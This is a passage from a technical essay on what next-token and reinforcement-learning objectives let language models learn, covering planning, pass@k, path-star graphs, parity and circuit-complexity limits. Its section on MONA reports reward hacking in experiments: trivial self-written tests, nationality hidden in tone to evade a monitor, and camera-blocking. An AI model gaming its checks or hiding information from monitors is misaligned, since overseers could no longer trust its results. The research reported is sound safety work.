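A network can therefore carry information about the future for several reasons, so finding such information doesn't show that training rewarded preparation. Rofin and colleagues removed individual features from Gemma 2, one of Google's open models, and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on later ones. They expected the features that mostly affected later tokens to be the most useful for reading off what the model would write up to five tokens ahead. Instead, those features tended to be less useful. This favours the breadcrumbs explanation for short-range look-ahead, in which features that help predict the next token also happen to help with later ones. But the readout was linear and looked only a few tokens ahead, so the result is weak evidence about longer plans, such as those researchers have found when models write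 rhyming verse.

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) compressed hidden states into a small set of codes and measured how much information the codes from before an answer shared with the codes from the answer itself. On tasks that require looking ahead, the earlier states held information about tokens well beyond the next one. Where local grammar was enough, the information was concentrated near the next token. Training models to predict several tokens at once, instead of just the next one, reduced purely short-sighted behaviour only modestly. One would expect a larger effect if planning were limited by how far ahead the training objective scores predictions. However, their measure averages over many inputs, and they do not treat it as a direct measure of planning.

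Each hidden state in a transformer must support the current prediction and serve as memory for later ones. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) argue that these jobs compete. They inserted an extra "predict" token after each token of text and made the predictions there, while the original position served as lasting memory. Later positions could draw on only the 64 most recent predict tokens. This lowered the loss by 0.042 to 0.068 nats at five model sizes, from 53 million to 1.7 billion weights, and the models needed about half the training data to match a standard transformer. Each training step took up to twice as long.

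Much of that gain comes from extra computation, since a control with the same extra step but with both jobs still combined captured between half and about 70% of it. Separating the jobs was worth about 0.02 nats at every size. Wu and colleagues found that the ordinary model sacrificed a similar 0.02 nats on present predictions, although the models and data differ so much that the agreement may be a coincidence. Monea and colleagues traced the gradients from losses up to 512 tokens ahead. At every distance, the memory positions received relatively more of this signal than positions in a standard transformer, and the prediction positions received less.

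### Reinforcement learning gives credit from the end

In pretraining, a later loss can train an earlier hidden state but not an earlier choice of token. Reinforcement learning, with its single reward for a whole response, removes that restriction. If a grader or an automatic check gives the response y to a prompt x a reward R(y), the basic policy-gradient update moves the weights along

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[(R(y)-b)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

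where π is the model's probability for each token and b is a baseline, such as the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. The sum is the same quantity that appears in next-token training. In pretraining, each token of a human-written passage gets a weight of one. Here the text comes from the model, and every token in a response gets the same weight, which depends on how the whole response turned out.

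Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a maths problem and two are correct. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the baseline is 0.25. Every token in the two correct responses gets a weight of 0.75, including those in any pointless detour, and every token in the six wrong ones gets −0.25. A phrase such as "let me check that" may be rare in published mathematics, but if responses that contain it tend to reach the correct answer, its probability rises. The trained system is still a next-token predictor in form, but it is no longer trained to match text that people wrote.

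Under this formula, the update is zero if all the responses fail, because every reward then equals the baseline. If the model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and makes 16 attempts per round, about 99.8% of the rounds on that problem will contain no success and so provide no signal. Outcome-based training can only strengthen what the model already produces at least occasionally, which is why researchers disagree about whether it adds abilities or only makes existing ones reliable.

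### The pass@k dispute

The dispute turns on a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a problem that a model solves with probability q on each attempt, it is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-q)^k$$

A test might have two problems, each of which the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves 2% of the time. Suppose training raises one to 90% and lowers the other to zero. The average score on a single attempt would then rise from 2% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the base model would solve each problem with probability 99.4%, while the trained model could solve at most one of the two. Training would have made the model far more useful but narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

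Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*. On mathematics, programming and visual reasoning tests, the trained models scored higher than their base models when k was small, but the base models overtook them when k was large. The reasoning in the trained models' successful answers was also already likely under the base models. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training methods they studied had mostly made the models better at sampling solutions that the base models could already produce. Training on a stronger model's outputs, by contrast, did extend the range of problems the models could solve.

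A high pass@k can come from lucky guesses, though. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked by hand that some of the base models' successes on hard problems rested on valid reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as a success only if another language model judged both the reasoning and the answer correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on AIME problems even at large k. This resolves the guessing problem only if the judge is reliable, which can't be taken for granted.

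*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argued that earlier studies had stopped training too soon. The team trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The trained model solved some puzzles that the base model had failed at every attempt. On other tasks, many of them mathematical, pass@k at large k stayed flat or fell, as in the results of Yue and colleagues. Training helped most on tasks where the base model had done poorly.

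*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers a cleaner test because the researchers knew exactly what the model had learned before reinforcement learning. They first taught it invented functions on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of them. The model then solved problems with deeper combinations than any in the reinforcement learning. Next-token training on correct solutions to the same problems did not have this effect. So outcome-based training can at least teach a model to combine skills it already has.

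A new ability is hard to define here because a language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability above zero. With unlimited attempts, any base model would write out any proof, and pass@k would go to one. Yue and colleagues' result is therefore about which problems a model can solve within a few hundred or a thousand attempts. Training can also extend that range in stages. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time, it succeeds about six times in a million. Practice on two-step problems, where it succeeds 9% of the time, can raise the success rate per step until the model solves the ten-step problem often enough to learn from it.

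The claim that a local objective limits computation gets no support from either possibility, that reinforcement learning adds abilities or that it doesn't. If it does, the limit of the pretrained model was not a limit of the network. If it doesn't, the base model already had the abilities that make trained models look impressive, and it got them mainly from next-token training. Evaluators could treat this kind of training as elicitation if Yue and colleagues are right.

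### Short horizons as a safety measure

Credit from the end of a task can also reward plans that nobody wanted. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way that the designer would reject. An agent that works in several steps can use an early step to corrupt the evaluation of a later one, and each step may look harmless. Some researchers have therefore proposed limiting how far ahead the training signal reaches.

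In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which are trained on an overseer's approval of their actions instead of the actions' outcomes. In 2020, Richard Ngo questioned the value of myopic training, arguing that a model can learn to optimise internally even when its training does not reward long-term results.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a method and tested it. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action a in state s that maximises the reward now plus the expected rewards later. MONA drops the later rewards and adds an approval score:

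$$\text{ordinary: } r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}r(s_j,a_j)\qquad\quad \text{MONA: } r^{I}(s_i,a_i)+r^{A}(s_i,a_i)$$

Here γ is a discount on later rewards, $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can still learn to take actions that help later, but only if the overseer expects them to. A step in MONA can be an entire response of many tokens, and credit runs from the end of the response back to its beginning, so MONA is short-sighted only across the steps of a task.

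Farquhar and colleagues tested it in three settings, with the same supervision for both methods.

In the programming setting, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. The reward for the test cases covered their correctness but not their thoroughness. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write trivial tests and then code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a high measured reward but scored low on a separate set of proper tests. Training with MONA produced better code but a lower measured reward. The researchers had prompted the model to start out as a bad programmer because it would otherwise have had little room to improve, so the experiment shows how such hacking can arise better than it predicts how often it would.

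In the loan setting, a model had to rewrite an application to remove the applicant's nationality, then make the loan decision from the rewritten text alone. The researchers set up the task so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances in more doubtful terms for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. It scored higher than should have been possible without knowing nationality, and the monitor caught almost nothing. Its performance collapsed when the researchers changed only the nationality. The MONA model's performance did not collapse under the same change, and it reached roughly the best score available without nationality.

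In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, but the model still hid it in the tone. This suggests that the model was not learning to evade the monitor. The researchers think it was already disinclined to mention nationality before training began.

The third setting was a small grid on which an agent pushes a box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that first blocks the camera can score twice. Farquhar and colleagues varied how far ahead the agent optimised. It did the intended task at a horizon of one step but blocked the camera at long horizons. When they added noise to the approval score, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but there was still a range of horizons at which it did so without blocking the camera.

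### What a short horizon costs and where it fails

An agent trained with MONA will almost by definition earn less measured reward than one trained on total reward, which is a loss when the reward is accurate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned that move, because no overseer would have approved of it in advance. They present the method as preparation for systems whose plans people can no longer judge, and do not recommend it for today's systems.

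The benefit also disappears if outcomes affect the approval score. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues computed approval by letting a frozen copy of the decision-maker finish the task and scoring the result. The agent learned to pass nationality on to the frozen copy, again through tone. So approval has to reflect whether a plan looks good beforehand, which rules out much of the easily obtained automatic feedback that makes reinforcement learning attractive. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the contrast between the methods in the grid setting and began to test learned approval scores. It treats the choice of approval as a spectrum, with ordinary reinforcement learning at the end where approval depends fully on outcomes.

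MONA does not prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming setting, a model could write code that recognises each test input and returns the expected output. MONA also leaves the agent with a reason to mislead the overseer about the current step.

### A limit on reward is not a limit on computation

MONA changes what training rewards but not the architecture, so with some setting of its weights, a MONA agent could perform any computation the ordinary agent can. Because training gives no credit for multi-step schemes, gradient descent is less likely to find and strengthen one. But the Gemini model in these experiments had already learned from a great deal of text in which people make long plans, and MONA doesn't remove what it learned there. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model with an instilled character might pursue reward hacks that its reinforcement learning never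 encouraged.

The sine task shows that such a change in the signal can still greatly affect what a network learns. Both networks had two layers of the same size, and ordinary training found weights that solve the task. Myopic training produced a network that scored about the same as a model that always answers zero. How far the signal reached determined which of the available computations the network learned. In next-token training on text, the signal reaches every earlier position the network can attend to, so the local score doesn't impose the limit that myopic training did.

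Wu and colleagues suggest that myopic models might be easier to interpret, because everything computed at a position would help predict the next token. Their proof that myopic training leads to a myopic solution assumes that the loss has only one local minimum, which isn't true of real networks. Circuit sharing is another obstacle, because a network that uses the same weights at every position can compute something at one position only because it was useful at another, even if no gradient passed between them. An auditor who knew that a model's training was myopic would still have to check what each position computes.

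## When next-token training finds an algorithm and when it does not

Gradient descent may not find an algorithm even when the network can represent it and the loss rewards it. The best evidence comes from small artificial tasks, where researchers know the right algorithm and can check whether the network learned it. Next-token training does well on these tasks when the text spells out steps that each follow easily from what came before. It can fail completely, even on easy problems, when the text gives the hardest step first.

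### Teacher forcing

Teacher forcing means training a network to predict each token from the true earlier tokens rather than its own guesses, as in pretraining. When the trained model generates text, it has to continue from its own tokens.

In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan designed a very simple task on which teacher forcing fails to produce an accurate next-token predictor. This failure in training is separate from the familiar objection that small errors might build up when a model writes a long answer.

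### The path-star task

A path-star graph has a start node with several separate paths of equal length leading out of it. Each node has a random number as its label. The model sees the connections in shuffled order, followed by the start and the goal, which is the end of one of the paths. It then has to write out the path from start to goal. With two paths, the whole text might be:

> 12→58, 7→20, 45→3, 7→31, 31→12, 20→45. From 7 to 58: 7, 31, 12, 58

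The only choice is whether to go from 7 to 31 or to 20. Working forwards means following both paths to see which one reaches 58. Working backwards is easier, because only one connection leads into 58 (from 12) and only one into 12 (from 31).

Teacher forcing makes most of the answer predictable without any of this. To predict 12, the network is given the true answer so far, "7, 31", and only has to find the connection that starts at 31. It can predict 58 from 12 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's cues. The shortcut doesn't work for 31, because two connections start at 7.

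They trained models on 200,000 graphs of one shape and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. The table gives the percentage of paths that GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model, got entirely right when each path had five nodes, counting the start.

| Number of paths | Random choice | Ordinary training | Teacherless training | Reversed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
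| 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

With ordinary training, the model did about as well as picking a path at random. A small transformer trained from scratch did no better. Neither did Mamba, which is not a transformer, so the failure is not limited to transformers. To check that the models were using the shortcut, the researchers gave them a randomly chosen first step. On all but the 20-path graphs, the models then followed the path it began to the end at least 95% of the time, whether or not that path led to the goal.

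Teacherless training replaces the true answer in the input with placeholder tokens, so the network has to predict the whole path from the graph alone. This removes the shortcut but makes the task much harder to learn. The small transformer learned it only on the easiest graph, and even GPT-2 Large failed with two paths of 20 nodes each. The last column gives results for ordinary teacher forcing on answers written from goal to start, where every step is a simple look-up.

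### Why the first step goes unlearned

The loss rewards the right first step. On a new two-path graph, a model that splits its probability evenly between the two first steps has a loss of 0.69 nats on that token, and the correct algorithm would reduce it to zero. On the training graphs, the models reduced this loss to zero by memorising the first steps, which did not help on new graphs.

According to Bachmann and Nagarajan, the shortcut removes the training signal that the network needed. The later tokens of the answer could have trained it to trace the path backwards, but once the network can predict those tokens by look-up, their loss is close to zero and they barely change the weights. Only the first step is then left to learn from, and predicting it takes several correct operations in a row. With four operations and ten candidates for each, there are 10,000 combinations. A combination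 with three of the four right does no better than chance, so the loss does not guide gradient descent toward the correct one. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge a gap in this argument. Every operation in this task is the same look-up, and a network inclined to repeat one operation would have only ten candidates to try.

They also trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first step. It got 50.2% on two-path graphs, which is about chance, so the shortcut does not interfere with learning the first step. That step is hard to learn by itself, and the shortcut prevents the rest of the answer from helping.

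Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same thing happens with stories. An author has to plan a twist before writing the scenes that set it up. A model trained on the finished story sees those scenes first and can predict the twist from the clues in them, so it may never learn to plan one. They did not test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text. They found a mild version in three-digit addition, which a small transformer learned faster when it wrote the sum starting from the last digit. Teacherless training also sped up learning, but by less.

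### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction is a less drastic change to the objective. The network still sees the true earlier tokens, but from each position it predicts the next k tokens instead of one. The loss at position t is the average over those k predictions:

$$\ell_t=-\frac{\log p_1(x_{t+1}\mid x_{\le t})+\dots+\log p_k(x_{t+k}\mid x_{\le t})}{k}$$

Here p₁ to p_k are the network's separate outputs, one for each distance ahead, and x with the subscript "≤t" stands for the tokens up to position t. With k = 1 this is ordinary next-token training. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the models still wrote their answers one token at a time, so only the training differed. On graphs with two paths of five nodes, accuracy with next-token training stayed at 50% however many graphs the model saw. Training the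 model to predict one extra token raised accuracy to 100% with half a million training graphs.

Huang and colleagues explain this with a two-layer transformer and paths of only three nodes. The token two places ahead is the goal, which already appears in the question. In their model, the output for that token reads directly from the first layer, so the first layer quickly learns to attend to the goal. The second layer only has to find the node that leads to the goal. Under next-token training, the loss improves only when both layers work together, so neither gets a clear signal alone. The proof covers a simplified network, but the same attention pattern appeared in an eight-layer transformer on larger graphs.

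They also tried a tree that branches at every step, where looking up the previous node never determines the next one. Without that shortcut, next-token training did start to learn the task as data and model size grew, but multi-token training still did better in most settings. The gains from multi-token training on other problems varied a lot. Predicting seven tokens raised accuracy from 10% to 87% on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. On Countdown, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60% to 65%.

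Results on creative tasks are similar. In *Roll the Dice & Look Before You Leap* (2025), Nagarajan and colleagues built simple tasks in which a model must invent something new that fits a pattern, such as naming two related items before naming what connects them. Training models to predict many tokens together produced more original and varied answers than next-token training.

*Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) names DeepSeek-V3 and Ling-V2 as large models trained with multi-token prediction. But *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that several multi-token methods made predictions of the immediate next token worse and did not solve every path-star graph. The paper's method trains the network to predict its next hidden state as well as the next token, and it solved close to 100% of the problems on every graph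 shape tested. Shi, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models*, point out that errors build up when a network predicts one hidden state from another over many steps.

Other methods have the network predict a summary of the upcoming text. *LightMTP* (Czinczoll, de Melo and Kallini, 2026) builds this summary from the model's own hidden states, which adds at most 1% to the number of weights. It reports gains in planning, coding and reasoning similar to those of earlier methods.

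All these objectives still add up many small terms, each computed from a fixed piece of text. In Huang and colleagues' test, looking one token further ahead was enough. The path-star failure therefore doesn't show that a model needs a reward for the whole answer.

### Changing the data instead

Bachmann and Nagarajan's table shows that ordinary next-token training can solve the task when the answers are reversed. In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) solved it without reversing anything. In some training examples, they copied a later part of the path to just before the difficult first step and put special markers around it. A copied part that begins one node before the goal takes only one backward look-up to predict. The loss was the usual one, except that it ignored the opening marker.

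On graphs with five nodes per path, accuracy rose to 100% with 2, 5 or 20 paths, compared with 50%, 20% and 5% for ordinary training. The models did not write any copied part when they answered. On graphs with two paths of ten nodes each, accuracy stayed near 50% when the models answered directly, but one version reached 91% when it first wrote a later part of the path as a goal.

Arvid Frydenlund has made the most thorough case that the task is a poor argument against next-token training. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (2024) reproduced the failure and then varied how the text presents the graph. When the question came before the graph and each path's connections were kept together and in order, all 11 training runs succeeded at every number of paths from two to five. Shuffling the connections brought the success rate back to zero.

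Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, kept the connections shuffled and found several other small changes that made the task learnable. One was to train the model to find the path to a random node, instead of always to the node at the end of a path. A nearby node takes fewer backward steps to trace, so the model gets easier versions of the same problem. Training on paths of different lengths has a similar effect. These changes leave the shortcut available, so Frydenlund argues that the shortcut is not the main obstacle. On this account, the model lacks practice on smaller parts of the problem.

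One of his negative results suggests that planning is not the hard part either. He asked models to list the first node of each path together with that path's end before answering. This requires following connections but making no choices, yet the models learned to solve the task in just 4 of 80 runs.

Frydenlund concludes that the original claim about next-token prediction is unfounded, or at least extremely limited. His conclusion seems right if the claim is that such training cannot learn the task. But none of his methods kept working as the graphs grew, and he tried at most five paths and 15 nodes per path. He also trained on an unlimited supply of new graphs. When he returned to a fixed dataset like the original one, asking for random nodes worked in only 3 of 20 runs. His results don't refute Bachmann and Nagarajan's milder claim that ordinary training may be less efficient on problems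 of this kind.

### What a linear predictor can learn

The strongest result on the other side is a theorem. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, considers a predictor far simpler than a transformer. It computes a weighted sum of the tokens so far and writes 1 if the sum reaches a threshold, or 0 if it does not:

$$z_t=\mathbf{1}\big[\,w_t\cdot(x,z_1,\dots,z_{t-1})+b_t\ge 0\,\big]$$

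Here x is the input, the z's are the tokens the predictor has written, and the weights w and b can differ at each step. One such step cannot compute even the exclusive or of two bits, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The predictor can compute it in three steps. It first writes whether at least one bit is 1, then whether both are, and the last token is 1 if the first answer is yes and the second is no.

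Each intermediate token records the output of one gate in a circuit, and later gates can use that output because the token is now part of the input. Every program that runs in a reasonable time corresponds to a circuit of reasonable size. A linear next-token predictor can therefore compute anything an ordinary computer can compute efficiently, if it writes enough intermediate tokens.

Malach also proves that such a predictor can learn to do this. When the training text shows every intermediate token, learning splits into many small problems with known answers, and standard methods solve each one efficiently. But keeping the chance of any error over 1,000 steps to 1% requires an error rate of about 0.001% per step.

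Malach proves that for each efficiently computable function "there exists a dataset" from which the predictor can learn it. The obvious way to produce that dataset is to run a program that already computes the function and record its steps. The theorem therefore shows that next-token training can pass on any efficient algorithm, but not that it will discover one that is missing from the text.

Malach defines the length complexity of a set of functions, for a given kind of predictor, as the smallest number of intermediate tokens with which some predictor of that kind can compute each function in the set. A more powerful predictor may need fewer tokens, but predicting each one may then be harder to learn.

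An experiment on multiplying two four-digit numbers shows how much intermediate steps help. Malach trained a simple network without attention on multiplications with every step written out, and it got 96.9% of new problems exactly right. GPT-4 had scored 5.3% in an earlier study, but the comparison is uneven because Malach's network was trained only on these worked problems. Malach concludes that the training scheme explains much of the power of language models. But the network's design also mattered, since a transformer with 70 million weights trained on the same text got only 72% of individual digits right.

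### Parity with and without the steps

The parity of a group of bits is 1 if the group contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. Suppose each training example is a string of six bits followed by the parity of the bits at certain hidden positions, which are the same in every example. If the hidden positions are 1, 3 and 4, the string 101101 has three 1s at those positions, so the next bit is 1.

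A learner that sees only the strings and answers has to work out which positions count. With six bits there are 64 possible groups, and with 50 bits there are about 10¹⁵. A learner that has found positions 1 and 3 but not 4 gives the right answer only when bit 4 is 0, which happens half the time, so the loss is the same for a nearly correct group as for a completely wrong one. Malach cites proofs that the number of steps needed by variants of gradient descent grows exponentially with the length of the string.

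Now suppose the text also shows the running parity after each position. For 101101 these are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. The running parity flips exactly when a bit is 1 and its position is in the group. Position 3 holds a 1 and the parity changes from 1 to 0, so position 3 must be in the group. Position 6 holds a 1 but the parity doesn't change, so position 6 is not in the group. Any example with a 1 at a given position shows whether that position is in the group, so for a 50-bit string, 20 random examples would almost certainly be enough to identify the whole group.

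The answer alone also contains enough information, but gradient descent cannot use it. Each example gives an equation about the unknown group, and school algebra adapted to 0s and 1s can solve about 50 such equations for 50 unknowns instantly.

Parity also shows the trade-off in length complexity. Computing the parity of 60 bits two at a time takes 59 steps, and finding the right pair at each step means searching fewer than 2,000 possibilities. Taking six bits at a time reduces this to 12 steps, but each step then has about 56 million possibilities. (Linear predictors can do better with cleverly chosen intermediate tokens, and need a number that grows only with the logarithm of the length.)

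The path-star answer also contains its intermediate steps, but the model must predict the first node before them. Bachmann and Nagarajan say that their result does not contradict Malach's theorem, because the theorem requires every token to be learnable from the ones before it. Reversing the path puts the steps in a usable order, like that of the running parities.

### The globality barrier

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Emmanuel Abbe, Samy Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more general measure of when a transformer can learn a target from examples, called the target's globality degree. This is roughly the smallest number of input tokens that a learner must consider together, along with a count of how often each token appears, to do noticeably better than chance. The parity of a hidden group of 20 bits among 40 has degree 20, because any 19 of the 40 bits give practically no information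 about the answer. The parity of the whole string has a very low degree, because the count of 1s determines it.

Abbe and colleagues argue that ordinary transformers cannot efficiently learn targets with a high globality degree, even when some setting of the weights would compute them. They call this the globality barrier and support it with experiments and a proof that holds only under extra assumptions. One example is a long chain of syllogisms, where the learner must combine all the links to tell whether the first term implies the last.

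Training on intermediate steps breaks the barrier, as long as each step depends on only a few tokens. Giving a model room to write before it answers is not enough if the training text doesn't show what to write there. Steps that help on problems of the lengths seen in training can still fail on longer ones, so Abbe and colleagues also designed a format in which each step depends only on the previous one and the original question. With this format, some models solved arithmetic problems up to six times longer than those in training.

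### Embers of autoregression

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), R. Thomas McCoy, Shunyu Yao and colleagues predicted that next-token training would make language models do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability should make no difference. One test used a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "stay here" becomes "fgnl urer". The same rule decodes any message, however strange. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and only 13% when it was an improbable string of words, according to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025).

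Bayes' rule explains why a predictor would behave this way if its decoding were unreliable. Suppose the letters are 10 times more probable under the true message than under a wrong one, but the wrong one is 100 times more common as English. A predictor that combines the two will favour the wrong message by 10 to 1. If it decoded every letter with certainty, it would rule out the wrong message however common it was. A predictor with the lowest possible loss on correctly decoded messages would therefore show no such effect. The effect appears when a model has learned the rule imperfectly and fills the gaps with likely text, which is also the best way for such a model to reduce its loss.

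Reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write a chain of thought, show the effect less strongly. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On shift ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It did about equally well on common and rare versions of most tasks, such as forming acronyms from first or second letters, where earlier models had shown large gaps. A gap reappeared on harder versions, such as sorting a list in which every word began with "i", where the model was better at alphabetical order than at the reverse.

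Accuracy also understated the difference between the two versions. The model got essentially every acronym right in both, but it used far more tokens on the rare one.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that letting a model run Python code might remove the problem, since a program for shifting letters works the same way on every message. Many systems in 2026 can do this. No one seems to have published a repeat of these tests on 2026 models, so the size of the effect in current systems is unknown, with or without tools.

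### Objective, data or gradient descent

Changing one part of training at a time is a reasonable way to assign these failures, and it gives different answers for different tasks.

Changing either the objective or the data alone fixes the failure on the path-star task. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) attributes the failure to optimisation under the next-token objective, since more graphs of the same kind do not help. That is fair, but the objective plays a limited part, because next-token and multi-token training both fully reward the correct path. Next-token training makes it easier for gradient descent to settle on a shortcut, and it needs text in a suitable order to avoid this.

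Models fail to learn parity from answers alone mainly because of gradient descent. Algebraic methods can learn it from the same data, and multi-token prediction would not help because there are no further tokens to predict. Gradient descent succeeds with the same objective once the running parities are added to the data. The sensitivity to probable answers reported in *Embers of Autoregression* comes more from the objective, because a model that is unsure lowers its loss by favoring what is common.

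None of these results identifies an efficiently computable function that next-token training could not teach with the right text, and Malach's theorem proves that no such function exists when the text shows every step. Real text often omits the steps or puts the conclusion before them. A published proof, for example, usually leaves out the failed attempts that led to it.

A model that writes a chain of thought could supply the missing steps itself, but it has to find useful ones. Frydenlund trained models to write the nodes of the correct path in any order before answering. Writing the nodes backwards from the goal would have made the task trivial, but the models did not find that order unless the training text contained it.

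## What one pass through the network can compute

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can take in one forward pass, whatever its training objective. The more the network can replace sequential steps with parallel computation, the fewer computations this limit rules out.

### Depth and parallel work

Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, which one person would do one after another. A large team could add the numbers in pairs, then add the 512 results in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. The team does the same number of additions, but its longest chain of steps is ten.

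Computer scientists describe such calculations as circuits, which are diagrams of simple operations called gates. Each gate takes its inputs from the data or from earlier gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Interpretability researchers also use the word "circuit" for a set of components inside a trained network.

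TC0 is the class of problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays fixed and their size grows at most polynomially with the input's length. The circuits use NOT gates, along with AND, OR and majority gates that can take any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, which lets a circuit count. To find the parity of a string of bits, for instance, a circuit can check in parallel whether the string has exactly one 1, exactly three, exactly five and so on, and output 1 if any check succeeds. With only AND, OR and NOT gates, circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can't do this for long strings. Multiplying two numbers of any length is also in TC0.

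### Why a forward pass stays inside TC0

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a log-precision transformer cannot solve any problem outside TC0 in one forward pass. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, August 2026) sets out the assumptions. The number of layers and the number of attention heads (the separate attention operations within a layer) stay fixed as the input grows. The numbers inside the network have a precision, in bits, proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, so the precision doubles when the input grows from a thousand tokens to a million. The transformer also has to answer directly, because a long enough chain of thought would lift the limit.

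Proofs of this kind replace each part of a layer with a small circuit. Attention averages over all positions, which requires gates that can count. Each layer then becomes a circuit of fixed depth, so a network with a fixed number of layers has a fixed total depth.

Precision matters because attention spread evenly over a million tokens gives each one a weight of a millionth. With a fixed number of bits, a network can't represent such weights once the input is long enough, and its forward pass can compute only a smaller class of functions, those of circuits without majority gates. Unlimited precision could take a transformer beyond TC0, but most researchers consider that unrealistic. Real models have fixed precision and a maximum input length, so the theorem describes an idealised version of them.

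For that idealised version, the bound is close to exact. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a proof that transformers can compute everything in TC0 if their vectors can lengthen with the input.

Every problem in TC0 has a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. A transformer of this kind that factored products of any length in one pass would therefore be a polynomial-time factoring algorithm, and nobody knows of one for ordinary computers. The next-token loss on Yudkowsky's lists of products followed by their factors thus rewards a computation that no known setting of the weights can perform.

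### Following a ball under five cups

Suppose a ball is under the first of five cups and a network has to track the ball through a list of swaps. After "swap 1 and 2", the ball is in position 2. "Swap 2 and 4" moves it to position 4, "swap 3 and 5" leaves it there, and "swap 4 and 5" moves it to position 5. If the first two swaps had come in the opposite order, the ball would have been in position 2 after them, so counting how often each swap occurs is not enough.

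In the 1980s, the computer scientist David Barrington proved that problems of this kind are as hard as any in a class called NC1. In NC1 circuits, each gate has at most two inputs, and the depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. If the fixed-depth circuits of TC0 could follow the ball through any list of swaps, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Most theorists believe the two classes are different, but no one has proved it. The difficulty starts at five cups, for the same algebraic reason that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree. With four cups or fewer, TC0 circuits are enough.

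These transformers provably stay within TC0. But Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it is open whether TC0 equals the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time, so nobody has proved that any such problem lies outside it.

Even if the conjecture is true, it may not matter for lists of practical length. A network can combine swaps the way the team added numbers. It merges neighboring swaps in pairs, each pair becoming one rearrangement of the cups, then merges the results in pairs until one rearrangement is left. A thousand swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty. If one round took two layers, a 26-layer network could do 13 rounds and follow the ball through 8,192 swaps. The network would fail on longer lists, but this is a much weaker limit than one swap per layer. Whether training would find these weights is a separate question, as the path-star task showed.

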